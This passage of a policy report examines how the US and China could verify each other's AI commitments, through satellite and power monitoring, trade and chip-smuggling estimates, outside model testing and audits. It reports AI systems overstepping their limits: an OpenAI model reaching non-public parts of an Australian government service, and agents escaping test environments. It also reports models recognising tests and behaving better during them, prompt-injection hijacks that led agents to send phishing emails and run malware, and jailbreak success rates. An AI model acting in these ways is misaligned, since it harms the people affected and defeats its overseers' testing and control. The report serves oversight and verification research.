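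A promise to stop training new models would also be hard to check by satellite if the company kept using the same chips to serve customers. Detailed meter readings could help, because training draws power in a different pattern from serving customers. But they wouldn't show what a model was learning or whether it was dangerous, and the host government would again control the meters.

Outsiders could learn more from a pattern of shutdowns than from a single one. If the fans stopped in the same week at several of one company's sites in different provinces, while neighbouring data centres kept running, a power cut would be an unlikely explanation. Foreign governments would then have good reason to ask the company and its government what had happened.

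## Trade records and the counting of AI chips

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a data centre, but the companies that made and sold the chips keep records of them. Most advanced AI chips also cross at least one border before anyone uses them, so customs officers in two countries should have records too. A government that wants to hide its compute controls only the records kept in its own country.

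Economists call the comparison of two countries' records of the same trade mirror statistics. If Hong Kong reports exporting $100 million of watches to China, China should report importing $100 million of watches from Hong Kong. The usual measure of disagreement is:

gap = log(exports in the seller's records) − log(imports in the buyer's records)

If China recorded only $80 million, the gap would be about 0.22.

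### Missing imports in China

Many gaps between importers' and exporters' trade records have innocent causes. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, and exporting countries usually don't, so the importer's figure tends to be higher. The two countries may record cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January in different years. Their customs services may also classify the same machine differently. Goods that pass through a third place cause the most trouble, because the buyer's country may record them as coming from where they were made or from where they were last loaded.

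*Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2003) found a way around these problems. It compared Hong Kong's and China's figures for 1,663 products in 1998 and looked at how the gap varied with China's import taxes. On average, China recorded slightly more than Hong Kong had sent. Hong Kong's re-exports of other countries' goods were more than five times as large as its own exports to China, and Chinese customs had apparently counted some of those goods as Hong Kong's. The size of the gap was therefore weak evidence of evasion. But a Taiwanese product is taxed at the same rate whether customs attributes it to Taiwan or to Hong Kong, so this confusion shouldn't make the gap grow with the tax rate.

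The gap did grow with the tax rate, by about 3% for each extra percentage point. Suppose Hong Kong shipped $100 million each of two products and Chinese customs recorded $90 million of the first. If the tax on the second were ten points higher, customs would typically record about $67 million of it.

Fisman and Wei also found that importers evaded tax largely by declaring goods as similar products with lower rates. In furniture, for example, tax rates within narrow categories differed by 20 points on average in 1996, and the gap between reported exports and imports was 64% higher for the items with the highest rates than for those with the lowest. When China made the rates uniform in 1997, that difference shrank to about 3%. Freight costs or re-exports are unlikely to have changed in the same way at the same time.

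In this case importers, perhaps with help from some customs officers, were deceiving the government.

### Testing China's growth with other countries' exports

If importers falsify what they declare to Chinese customs, economists have good reason to use figures from the exporting countries' customs services instead, which Beijing can't adjust. Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2019) did this in *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* to test China's reported growth. A growing economy buys more foreign materials and consumer goods, and in countries with reliable statistics, import growth closely tracks GDP growth.

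Fernald and his co-authors took 14 Chinese indicators, including GDP, and tested all 16,383 possible combinations of them. For each combination, they extracted the common movement and checked how well it matched the exports to China that its trading partners reported. Electricity was the best single indicator. The best combination had eight indicators, including electricity, rail freight, retail sales and industrial production. Adding GDP to such combinations made very little difference. Since 2013, reported GDP growth had been much smoother than either these trade figures or the other indicators, and they concluded that this smoothness was largely spurious.

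Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, was running a province in 2007 when he reportedly said that he followed electricity use, rail cargo and bank lending, and that GDP figures were "for reference only".

The test removes long-run trends before making comparisons, so, like the Federal Reserve economists' model, it can detect smoothing but not a constant exaggeration. The San Francisco Fed's *The China Cyclical Activity Tracker*, which continues the eight-indicator index, put activity at the end of 2025 about half a standard deviation below its trend, a mild slowdown. It also warns that trade disputes have probably made partners' exports less informative since about 2018. When Washington bans the sale of a chip, American exports to China fall even if the Chinese economy is booming.

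### From chips sold to chips owned

Mirror statistics are difficult to apply directly to AI chips because customs codes are too broad. World Trade Atlas points out that the codes cover all processors, memory and computer assemblies and can't separate AI chips from the parts of an ordinary PC. Trade figures also track goods rather than the companies behind them. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) notes that the United States has a surplus in chip trade with South Korea, one of the world's most important chip makers. An AI chip may also leave Taiwan as a component and enter its final country inside a server, in which case the two customs services record different products.

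Epoch AI therefore starts from company accounts. It divides a chip maker's revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold, then converts that number to H100-equivalents.

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten reported Epoch AI's totals as 20.2 million "chips", of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts H100-equivalents, not physical chips, and the two numbers can differ greatly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it supplies to Google, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s.

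The table below combines Epoch's figures for the end of 2025. The first row is calculated from the 71% share that Epoch gives for the five companies.

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.12 |
| Everyone else | 3.36 |
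| Total | 20.2 |

Epoch AI estimated the "traced" figures in the first row from Nvidia's revenue, without following the chips to a building. Nvidia says that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue, but it doesn't publish each customer's share. Epoch AI divides the revenue using analysts' estimates and adjusts them where a company's spending suggests a different figure. For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's sales in 2025 from 11% to about 13%. It also assumes that all the chips Nvidia attributes to its largest customers went to those customers.

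The 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the last row aren't necessarily hidden. Their owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments such as Canada's and France's, and Tesla, which has said it had 120,000 for training. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could identify many of these owners too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They offer this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

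That limit is too low for an opaque government, because it counts every chip with a known owner as visible. Epoch assigns the 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and does not break the figure down by company. The five operating Chinese sites in its data centre directory hold about 340,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of the total, even though the site figures are almost a year newer. The Chinese government could assemble a large secret cluster from chips its companies bought legally.

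Delays also create gaps, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that builds servers, and the chips may take months to reach a working data centre. At the end of 2025 Nvidia held another $21 billion of inventory that Epoch's totals leave out. These delays matter because the industry is growing so fast that Broadcom's shipments in one quarter of 2026 equalled a tenth of all the compute in the table.

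In October 2026, Epoch released a newer count that uses customs records to estimate where chips ended up. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips it made itself. China's share in the ownership table is only 5.5%. Location and ownership can differ because a company can keep its chips abroad, and the two counts may cover different periods. Smuggling could also explain much of the difference, because adding Epoch's central estimate of smuggled chips to the table would raise China's share to about 9%.

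### How many chips smugglers brought into China

The United States has banned the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Three estimates of how many arrived anyway are:

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
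| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, a real cloud company acts as a front, orders large numbers directly and passes on part of them. As a rough check, the researchers found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied around 100,000 H100s, although sellers can exaggerate and may advertise the same chips twice.

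Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, it adds up the chips in indictments and news reports, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling to reach about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer, for a total of about 700,000.

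The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. If reporters and prosecutors had found 80% of it, and every allegation were true, 282,000 known cases would imply about 350,000 in total. If they had found only 10%, the total would be about 2.8 million. Epoch's central guess is 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips.

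The three estimates do not independently confirm each other. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch modelled its count of dealers on CNAS's work. Epoch also used two methods that share some cases. Averaging the two methods makes the final range narrower than either method's own, which probably overstates how much anyone knows.

Two cases supply almost 90% of the known total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The indictment says that $510 million worth reached China, and suggests elsewhere that most of the rest did too. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. This is a mirror comparison within one company, and the missing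 50,000 could have an innocent explanation, such as storage. Epoch allows that none of them may have gone to China.

Prosecutions have confirmed far less smuggling than Epoch AI estimates. Of the cases Epoch listed in April 2026, only one has a figure from a plea deal. That figure is 1,776 H100s, about a quarter of one percent of Epoch's central estimate. Large-scale smuggling is still very likely, since several news organizations found dealers, contracts and photographs of the chips, but estimates of its size depend mostly on modelling.

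Customs records would do little to narrow the range. Fisman and Wei could detect evasion because Hong Kong's exporters had no strong reason to lie about what they shipped. Chip smugglers deceive the authorities at both ends. They can import the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia and then relabel them as tea or toys for the journey to China, so the export and import records for that journey will match.

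### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how a true statement about one training run can leave the larger question open. In December 2024 the company published a technical report on its V3 model, which performed about as well as leading American models of the time. According to the report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.6 million.

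Outsiders can check part of this claim. A standard approximation for the compute needed to train a model is:

operations = 6 × parameters active at a time × tokens of training text

V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek said it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so training needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by the 2.66 million chip-hours of the main training run gives about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip. That is roughly a third of the H800's maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic and a sixth in the faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both are ordinary levels of efficiency, so the reported chip-hours are plausible. The calculation doesn't prove them, because although anyone can count the parameters in V3's published weights, the number of tokens comes only from DeepSeek.

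Many news reports treated $5.6 million as the whole cost of building the model, although the technical report said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The report also didn't say how many chips DeepSeek had in total. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, but it didn't publish enough evidence for others to check the number. The estimate doesn't contradict DeepSeek's figure of 2,048, since a company can own many chips and use only some of them for one training run.

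The H100s are the most contentious part, because Nvidia could never legally sell them to China. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of them. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. A few months later, DeepSeek said in a *Nature* paper that training its R1 model, which builds on V3, had cost $294,000 on 512 H800s. It also acknowledged owning A100s, an older chip, and using them for preparatory experiments. Neither side has published an inventory or purchase records. There is still dispute over how many chips DeepSeek had, how it got them and how much it spent on research in total.

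A cluster of 2,048 H800s, the size DeepSeek reported using to train V3, would draw roughly two megawatts, far below the ten megawatts at which a data centre can be reliably found in satellite images. If DeepSeek hadn't announced V3, a foreign government would have had trouble discovering the training run from satellite images or trade figures.

### Chips that never cross a border

Foreign sales records are becoming less useful for estimating China's compute because China is making more of its own chips. According to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, Chinese companies' compute grew from about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025 (a slightly different estimate from the one in the table). Nvidia's legal sales account for only about 400,000 of that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's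 main source of AI computing power within the preceding year, at least by the chips' rated speed.

Nvidia tells American investors how much revenue it earns from chip sales to Chinese companies, and they can sue if the figures are false. But when a Chinese factory makes a chip for Huawei and Huawei sells it to a Chinese customer, foreign companies and customs services may have no record of it. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing capacity as lower bounds for similar reasons, citing limited coverage and the general opacity of data on China's computing infrastructure.

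Outsiders can still watch what chip factories buy. Only three companies, two South Korean and one American, produce the high-bandwidth memory used in frontier AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this concentration would make it feasible to track every new frontier chip from the factory onwards. The method will work for Chinese chips only while the factories making them depend on foreign supplies, which smugglers can also target. CNAS notes that Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has been under American investigation over chips it made for Huawei.

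Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China by renting them from data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including rented, smuggled and Chinese-made chips. That is two and a half times the figure in the ownership table. Rented chips are easier to check because the foreign data centre operators have records that Beijing doesn't control.

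Even a good national count would leave room for a secret project. Parshall estimates that about 20,000 H100s running for two years could reach the limit in two of the proposed agreements. Epoch's range for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough for 65 such projects. To rule out even one, inspectors would need to track individual chips by serial number, including those sold years ago. As a step toward this, CNAS recommends software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip isn't in China.

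Chip counts can help find undeclared projects, but they provide almost no evidence about AI incidents. An agent running on chips that a company bought legally and declared in full can still escape its test environment.

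## Outside tests of AI models

Outsiders can test many Chinese models to learn how they behave, which counting chips doesn't show. China's leading developers release many of their best models with open weights, so a laboratory abroad can download one, run it on its own servers and ask it anything. The developer can't watch the test or give the inspector a better-behaved version than the public gets, a substitution that Brundage named as an easy way to mislead auditors. Anyone who doubts the results can download the same file and repeat the test.

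The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, in the summer of 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the model from Hugging Face and used the settings that Z.ai recommends. They then reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, one in science and one in mathematics. Because the scores matched, a bad result on another test probably didn't come from a faulty setup. Small details still matter, since the model scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics problems without a special instruction that Z.ai had written.

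### What China requires before release

Chinese companies have to assess their chatbots before the public can use them, so an official can truthfully say that a model has passed a safety assessment. Whether that should reassure a foreign government depends on what the assessment covers.

China's AI registration system grew out of an algorithm registry that opened in March 2022 for services that recommend content. Companies had to file within ten working days of providing a service, so they were notifying the regulator rather than applying for a licence, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a CNAS report on the risks that Chinese AI poses to American security, reports that developers of public-facing AI products now have to submit documents and pass a security assessment before launch. The internet regulator can take down services that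 haven't filed, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). ChinaTalk's sources described the procedure as poorly formalized and constantly changing, and they sometimes contradicted each other about the details.

The technical standard for these assessments took effect in November 2025. It is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the output they sample must be free of 31 listed risks:

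| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions for each |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets | 5 | 20 |
| Violating people's rights, such as privacy and reputation | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine | 2 | 20 |

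Developers also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every question about China.

The list has no separate entry for help with weapons, help with cyberattacks, or a model acting outside its operators' control. A tester could count bomb-making instructions as promoting terrorism or endangering national security. But the standard is mostly about whether a model's text is acceptable, and a developer could meet it without measuring how much the model would help a hacker. The pass mark also applies to the average across all questions. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern terrorism, a model could answer all 50 badly and the rest well, and still score 97.5%.

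About three quarters of the risks listed in the standard concern discrimination, commerce, personal rights and accuracy, and Western companies also try to stop their models promoting terrorism. Remler's conclusion that China's AI rules are "not about safety in the Western sense" but an instrument of political control therefore goes too far as a description of the standard. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised some of the practices that Chinese rules require, such as labelling AI-made content and reporting incidents. But a foreign government can learn very little from a Chinese model's pass about the dangers it would worry about most.

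Chinese experts do worry about those dangers. In September 2025, China's most influential AI standards body published a framework that discusses the abuse of open-weight models and loss of control over AI, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group that studies AI risks, reports in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2026) that a third version followed in September 2026. These frameworks aren't binding. The regulator has preferred updating them to issuing new laws, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Zhang Linghan, a law professor listed among the standard's drafters, has said that Chinese rules for the most advanced AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules rely mainly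 on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

### American and British results

An AI agent that handles someone's email may read messages that contain instructions from an attacker. In 2025 CAISI tested whether agents would obey such instructions. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the test, were on average 12 times more likely to obey them than agents running on leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

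A ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked, since a twelvefold difference could be 1% against 12% or 8% against 96%. In one set of tests the attacks succeeded 48% of the time against DeepSeek and never against the American models, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. When CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests and the American models with 8%.

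These results describe DeepSeek's models in 2025, not Chinese models in general. Less than a year later, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, with four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. None worked. CAISI also used an automated system that keeps refining its attacks, and GLM-5.2 held out against it longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. Remler's June 2026 report still gave the twelvefold figure in the present tense for "DeepSeek-based agents", although the figure came from a model about a year old.

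GLM-5.2 did less well on other tests. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software. This may not be a failure, because security researchers do the same work to find flaws before criminals do. The model also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded how complete the answers were, not whether they were correct, so the result may overstate how much the model would help someone build a weapon.

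Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. They published the results within a week of the release in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack.

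The China Media Project ran a much simpler test in late 2025. Its researchers got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological weapon. This took about five minutes, while Britain's institute has needed up to seven hours to get past the safeguards of some other models. The project published no success rate, so its test doesn't show how often the safeguards failed.

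DeepSeek had already disclosed in its technical papers that jailbreaks worked up to three times as often on its model as on comparable ones from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. It said a separate "risk control system" dealt with this. The China Media Project ran its tests on DeepSeek's own website, where that system was presumably switched on, and still got the instructions.

### Results from Chinese testers

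China has no direct equivalent of CAISI. In early 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the British and American institutes, but the association mainly represents China abroad and doesn't test models itself, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Singer and colleagues say that several of its members do test models, both for content the government dislikes and for catastrophic risks, such as helping users make dangerous chemicals, but that the quality of the tests is "sometimes unclear".

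One member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), belongs to the industry ministry. In July 2025 it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the company now called Z.ai. It put two at high risk, nine at medium, three at low and one in the safest category. However, ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymized most of its results. Anyone can download the models, but outsiders can't check a rating without knowing which model received it.

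Shanghai AI Laboratory, another member, tests for dangers that the national standard doesn't list, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and models that copy themselves. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, where red means the developer should stop. In its 2025 tests, none of the recent models reached the red zone, but this result is reassuring only if the laboratory set the red-zone threshold correctly.

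Concordia AI compares models from 15 developers around the world. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, only Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for safeguards, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. A fifth of all models scored below 60. Concordia also tested the models' honesty, on the theory that a model that misrepresents its abilities or intentions may later be hard to control. Only four models scored above 80 on that test, and 30% scored below 50. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse had improved but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. Three months later it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

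### Is CAISI a fair judge?

CAISI is part of a government that competes with China and wants American companies to win. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the 2025 evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The results can also affect sales. In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering new disclosure rules for American companies that use Chinese models (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*). Scholars such as Dong therefore see American safety standards as partly a way to protect American firms.

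CAISI's record suggests that its politics affect its press releases more than its measurements. It reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. An agency producing only propaganda would probably have left out these results. Remler criticizes CAISI for doing too little. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months late, while most research focused on American developers.

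Honest testers can still reach very different conclusions by choosing different tests. DeepSeek's own report made V4 Pro look about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. These are some of CAISI's scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond, public) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
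| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025, public) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, mostly secret) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, secret) | 44 | 60 | 78 |

V4 Pro nearly matched or beat Opus 4.6 on the public tests but fell well behind on the secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so secret questions are a better guide to real ability. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. The main advantage of open weights is that outsiders can repeat the tests, but a Chinese scientist who downloads V4 Pro can't repeat a test whose questions only CAISI has. Testers could get around this by publishing the questions after they finish using them, or by letting each side write half.

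The comparison of safeguards has a different weakness. When CAISI tested how well models resist misuse and hijacking, it left on the extra filters that American companies run around their models, but added none to the Chinese ones. This is realistic for a business that downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it without filters, but less fair to Z.ai's engineers, because some of the gap may come from the filters rather than the models. CAISI could also have compared models without filters, since it had unfiltered versions of some American models, which it used to measure their hacking skills.

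The language of a test can also affect its results. In CAISI's test of political bias, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English, so a tester who used only English would have missed most of the censorship. Scores can also vary slightly when the same test is repeated. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on a benchmark of software attacks in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint British and American report two weeks later, perhaps because of small changes in the setup.

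### What testers in different countries agree on

CAISI and Concordia both found that in 2025 the leading American models had stronger safeguards against misuse than most Chinese ones, and DeepSeek's own figure is consistent with this. Concordia's finding is especially useful because the group is based in Beijing and has no obvious reason to favor Anthropic and OpenAI. Concordia also reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in early 2026, which fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack and jailbreak than earlier Chinese models.

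The testers' agreement is weaker evidence if they use similar public benchmarks, since a badly designed benchmark would skew all their results in the same way. British participation in the Kimi K3 tests also adds only limited independence, because the two institutes worked together and their governments are allies.

The United States and China have little to compare on loss of control. CAISI's 2026 assessments of Chinese models cover general ability, hacking, hijacking and biology, but not whether a model would deceive or resist its operators. Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory do test for such behavior. If CAISI ran similar tests on the same open-weight models, the two countries could compare results without sharing secrets.

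### What testing can't establish

Outsiders can't download models that a company or an army keeps private. One of the two OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, so no foreign government could have tested it beforehand. A company could also publish a well-behaved model and use a more dangerous one internally.

The hosted service that people use may differ from the downloadable model. It may have extra filters, as DeepSeek's does, or the company may have changed the model since publishing it. CAISI warns that tests of hosted services could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Testers can send questions to the hosted service, but the company can see them and could give more careful answers to anyone it suspects is an inspector.

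A clean result also leaves room for rare failures. If a model fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a simple rule:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / *n*

After 1,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If people gave the model 10 million tasks a day, there could still be up to 30,000 failures a day. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use. It doesn't apply to GLM-5.2's perfect record against public attacks, for example, because a serious attacker would invent new ones.

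Test results don't reliably show how a model behaves in real use if the model can tell that it is being tested. In February 2026, an international report backed by more than 30 countries warned that models were learning to do this (Fattahi, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real tasks, but recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a failure rate of only 1%, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error. Open weights help somewhat because researchers can examine the model's internal calculations for signs that it has recognized a test, but these methods are still unreliable.

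Outside testers also can't learn a model's history by testing it. For example, they can't tell from GLM-5.2's weights whether the model ever escaped from a test environment at Z.ai, or whether anyone reported such an escape.

### What auditors with deeper access could add

An auditor with inside access could look into some of these questions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts check developers' safety claims using non-public information, including models' internal workings, training records, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. Training records could show whether a model was trained on the benchmark questions. Records of computing power could reveal a large training run that the company hadn't disclosed. Employees could describe incidents, or bad test results that managers had left out of a published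 report. Auditors would also examine models that the company uses only internally, and would withdraw their conclusions if a model changed so much that they no longer held.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best audits done today, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level requires more access and covers the whole company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors can rule out serious deception only at the highest level. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, for technical and organizational reasons, so even a government that cooperated fully couldn't currently prove that one of its companies was hiding nothing.

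An opaque government would have several reasons to refuse foreign auditors. Chip records might reveal smuggled hardware, and whether DeepSeek used any is disputed. Other files might contain censorship orders or show work for the army or the intelligence services, which Chinese law obliges companies to assist. Employees who spoke frankly to an auditor could break secrecy laws. The auditors might also be spies, or learn about weaknesses that their own government could exploit. The US government would have much the same objections to Chinese auditors at an American company that supplies the Pentagon.

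Some Chinese researchers are looking for arrangements that both the US and Chinese governments could accept. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, examines how far each country could check the other's commitments.

Domestic auditors are one possible compromise. In the same month, Concordia AI published its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek had commissioned. According to the assessment, Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These are better terms than many Western reviews can offer. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who looked at American and Chinese companies, called the companies' outside reviews "far from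 independent".

But DeepSeek still chose its auditor, and an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be paid in other ways. Foreign testers could repeat any part of Concordia's work that needed only published weights and questions, but not interviews or inspections inside the company. If a Chinese auditor found evidence of a serious accident there and the government forbade publication, outsiders might never learn that the audit had taken place.

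## What the evidence means for AI agreements

The agreement between the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents consists of one published sentence. After a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September 2026, the two governments announced that they would "establish a bilateral communication channel" for such incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are almost identical. However, the White House wrote "super intelligence", or SI, Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both countries had agreed to use it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese version, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), still uses "AI". The difference in wording would matter if one side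 later argued that "super intelligence" meant only the most advanced models.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in New York five days earlier. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), so either government could abandon the channel without breaking a treaty.

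In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen the following week, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Afterwards, Bessent listed the promise about humans in military decisions among the trip's major achievements, AsiaOne reported. Neither government seems to have announced that the incident channel is working. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

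### What the announcements leave out

The two governments haven't said which incidents the channel covers, who will staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The published sentence also sets no deadline for a warning and doesn't give the receiving country a right to ask questions.

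An incident in June 2026 shows why the definition matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise at OpenAI, a model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports Medicare statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the channel covers only serious harm, the United States would have had nothing to report. If it covers any AI system that acts outside its operators' control, the United States should have told China about the incident, even though it didn't affect China. Australia, which was affected, isn't part of the arrangement.

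Vague criteria could also cause a crisis. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

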